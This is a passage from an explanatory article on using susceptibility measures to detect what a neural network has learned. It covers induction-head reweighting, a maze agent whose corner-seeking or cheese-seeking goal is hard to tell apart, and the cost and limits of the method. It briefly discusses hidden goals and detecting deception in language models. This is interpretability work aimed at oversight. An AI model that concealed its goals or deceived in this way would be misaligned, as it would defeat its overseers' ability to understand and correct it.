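| 0 | Almost no induction heads formed |
| 1 | One induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed earlier |
| 4 | Formed earlier and more strongly, often with three heads |

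This confirms that the measurements found data on which the circuit depends. It is less clear how much the susceptibilities contributed, because a simple search for repeated word pairs would have found many of the same tokens, and removing repetition should make a repetition circuit harder to learn. Comparing these models with ones reweighted using such a search would settle this. Giving the selected tokens no weight also had the side effect of changing the susceptibilities to numbers and parts of words, and every reweighted model had a higher loss on the original data than the unweighted one.

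The bracket experiment in the same paper used whole-network susceptibilities to shift which of two rules networks learned. Elliott and colleagues informally tried to apply the method to the maze by designing starting states that would change how the phase 3 clusters formed, but the results weren't clear enough to pursue.

### What it would take to read a goal

Component-level measures can detect changes that a whole-network measure misses. In one experiment in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, a transformer learned to predict the motion of colliding particles. The researchers measured its susceptibility, or response, to data with stronger collisions. The attention heads' susceptibility switched from positive to negative just as the network learned to handle collisions, while the value for the whole network stayed flat. But the researchers chose to vary collision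 force because they already suspected it mattered.

The same is true of goals. In the maze experiment, the researchers knew about the corner and the cheese, and grouped the states accordingly. Without that knowledge, they would have had six numbers for each of 14,520 states and no label identifying the corner. For a language model, *Patterning* suggests requiring that no component respond to patterns of deception, but someone would first have to supply examples of deception and decide which responses count.

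Some evidence suggests that the patterns can be found without labels. *Patterning* cites work by Gordon and colleagues in which half of the susceptibility clusters in one small language model matched features found in a larger one with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal signals into parts. Agreement between the two methods makes the clusters more credible, though a cluster of similar text doesn't by itself identify a goal.

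Like a single λ, these measures need inputs on which the candidate goals differ. Adding states with the cheese outside the corner could separate a corner-seeking agent from a cheese-seeking one, but calculating the regret from those states requires observing what the agent does there, which already reveals its goal. Susceptibilities would then help explain which components produce the behaviour. They are most likely to reveal a goal in advance in cases like the 20 states near the corner, where an agent's response hints at something it hasn't yet learned to do.

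Finally, the estimates come from the same sampler and share its weaknesses. In the maze study, the researchers kept the strong pull towards w\* and didn't systematically test whether the clusters persist under other settings. For agents trained with partly random cheese positions, the clusters didn't consistently appear when susceptibilities were estimated with uniformly random positions, even late in phase 3. Before the agent reaches an optimal policy, changing the distribution also raises the problem that checkpoints may not be minima.

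The largest model for which these papers report susceptibilities is Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Elliott and colleagues cite that result from separate 2026 work by Murfet and colleagues. In the maze study, sampling took about 9,000 GPU-hours, three times as long as training all the agents. Measuring a language model's loss on a piece of text takes one pass through the network, whereas measuring an agent's regret normally requires running episodes. Elliott and colleagues propose applying susceptibilities to reward models and to language models trained with human feedback, but say this will require a substitute for regret that takes less computation.
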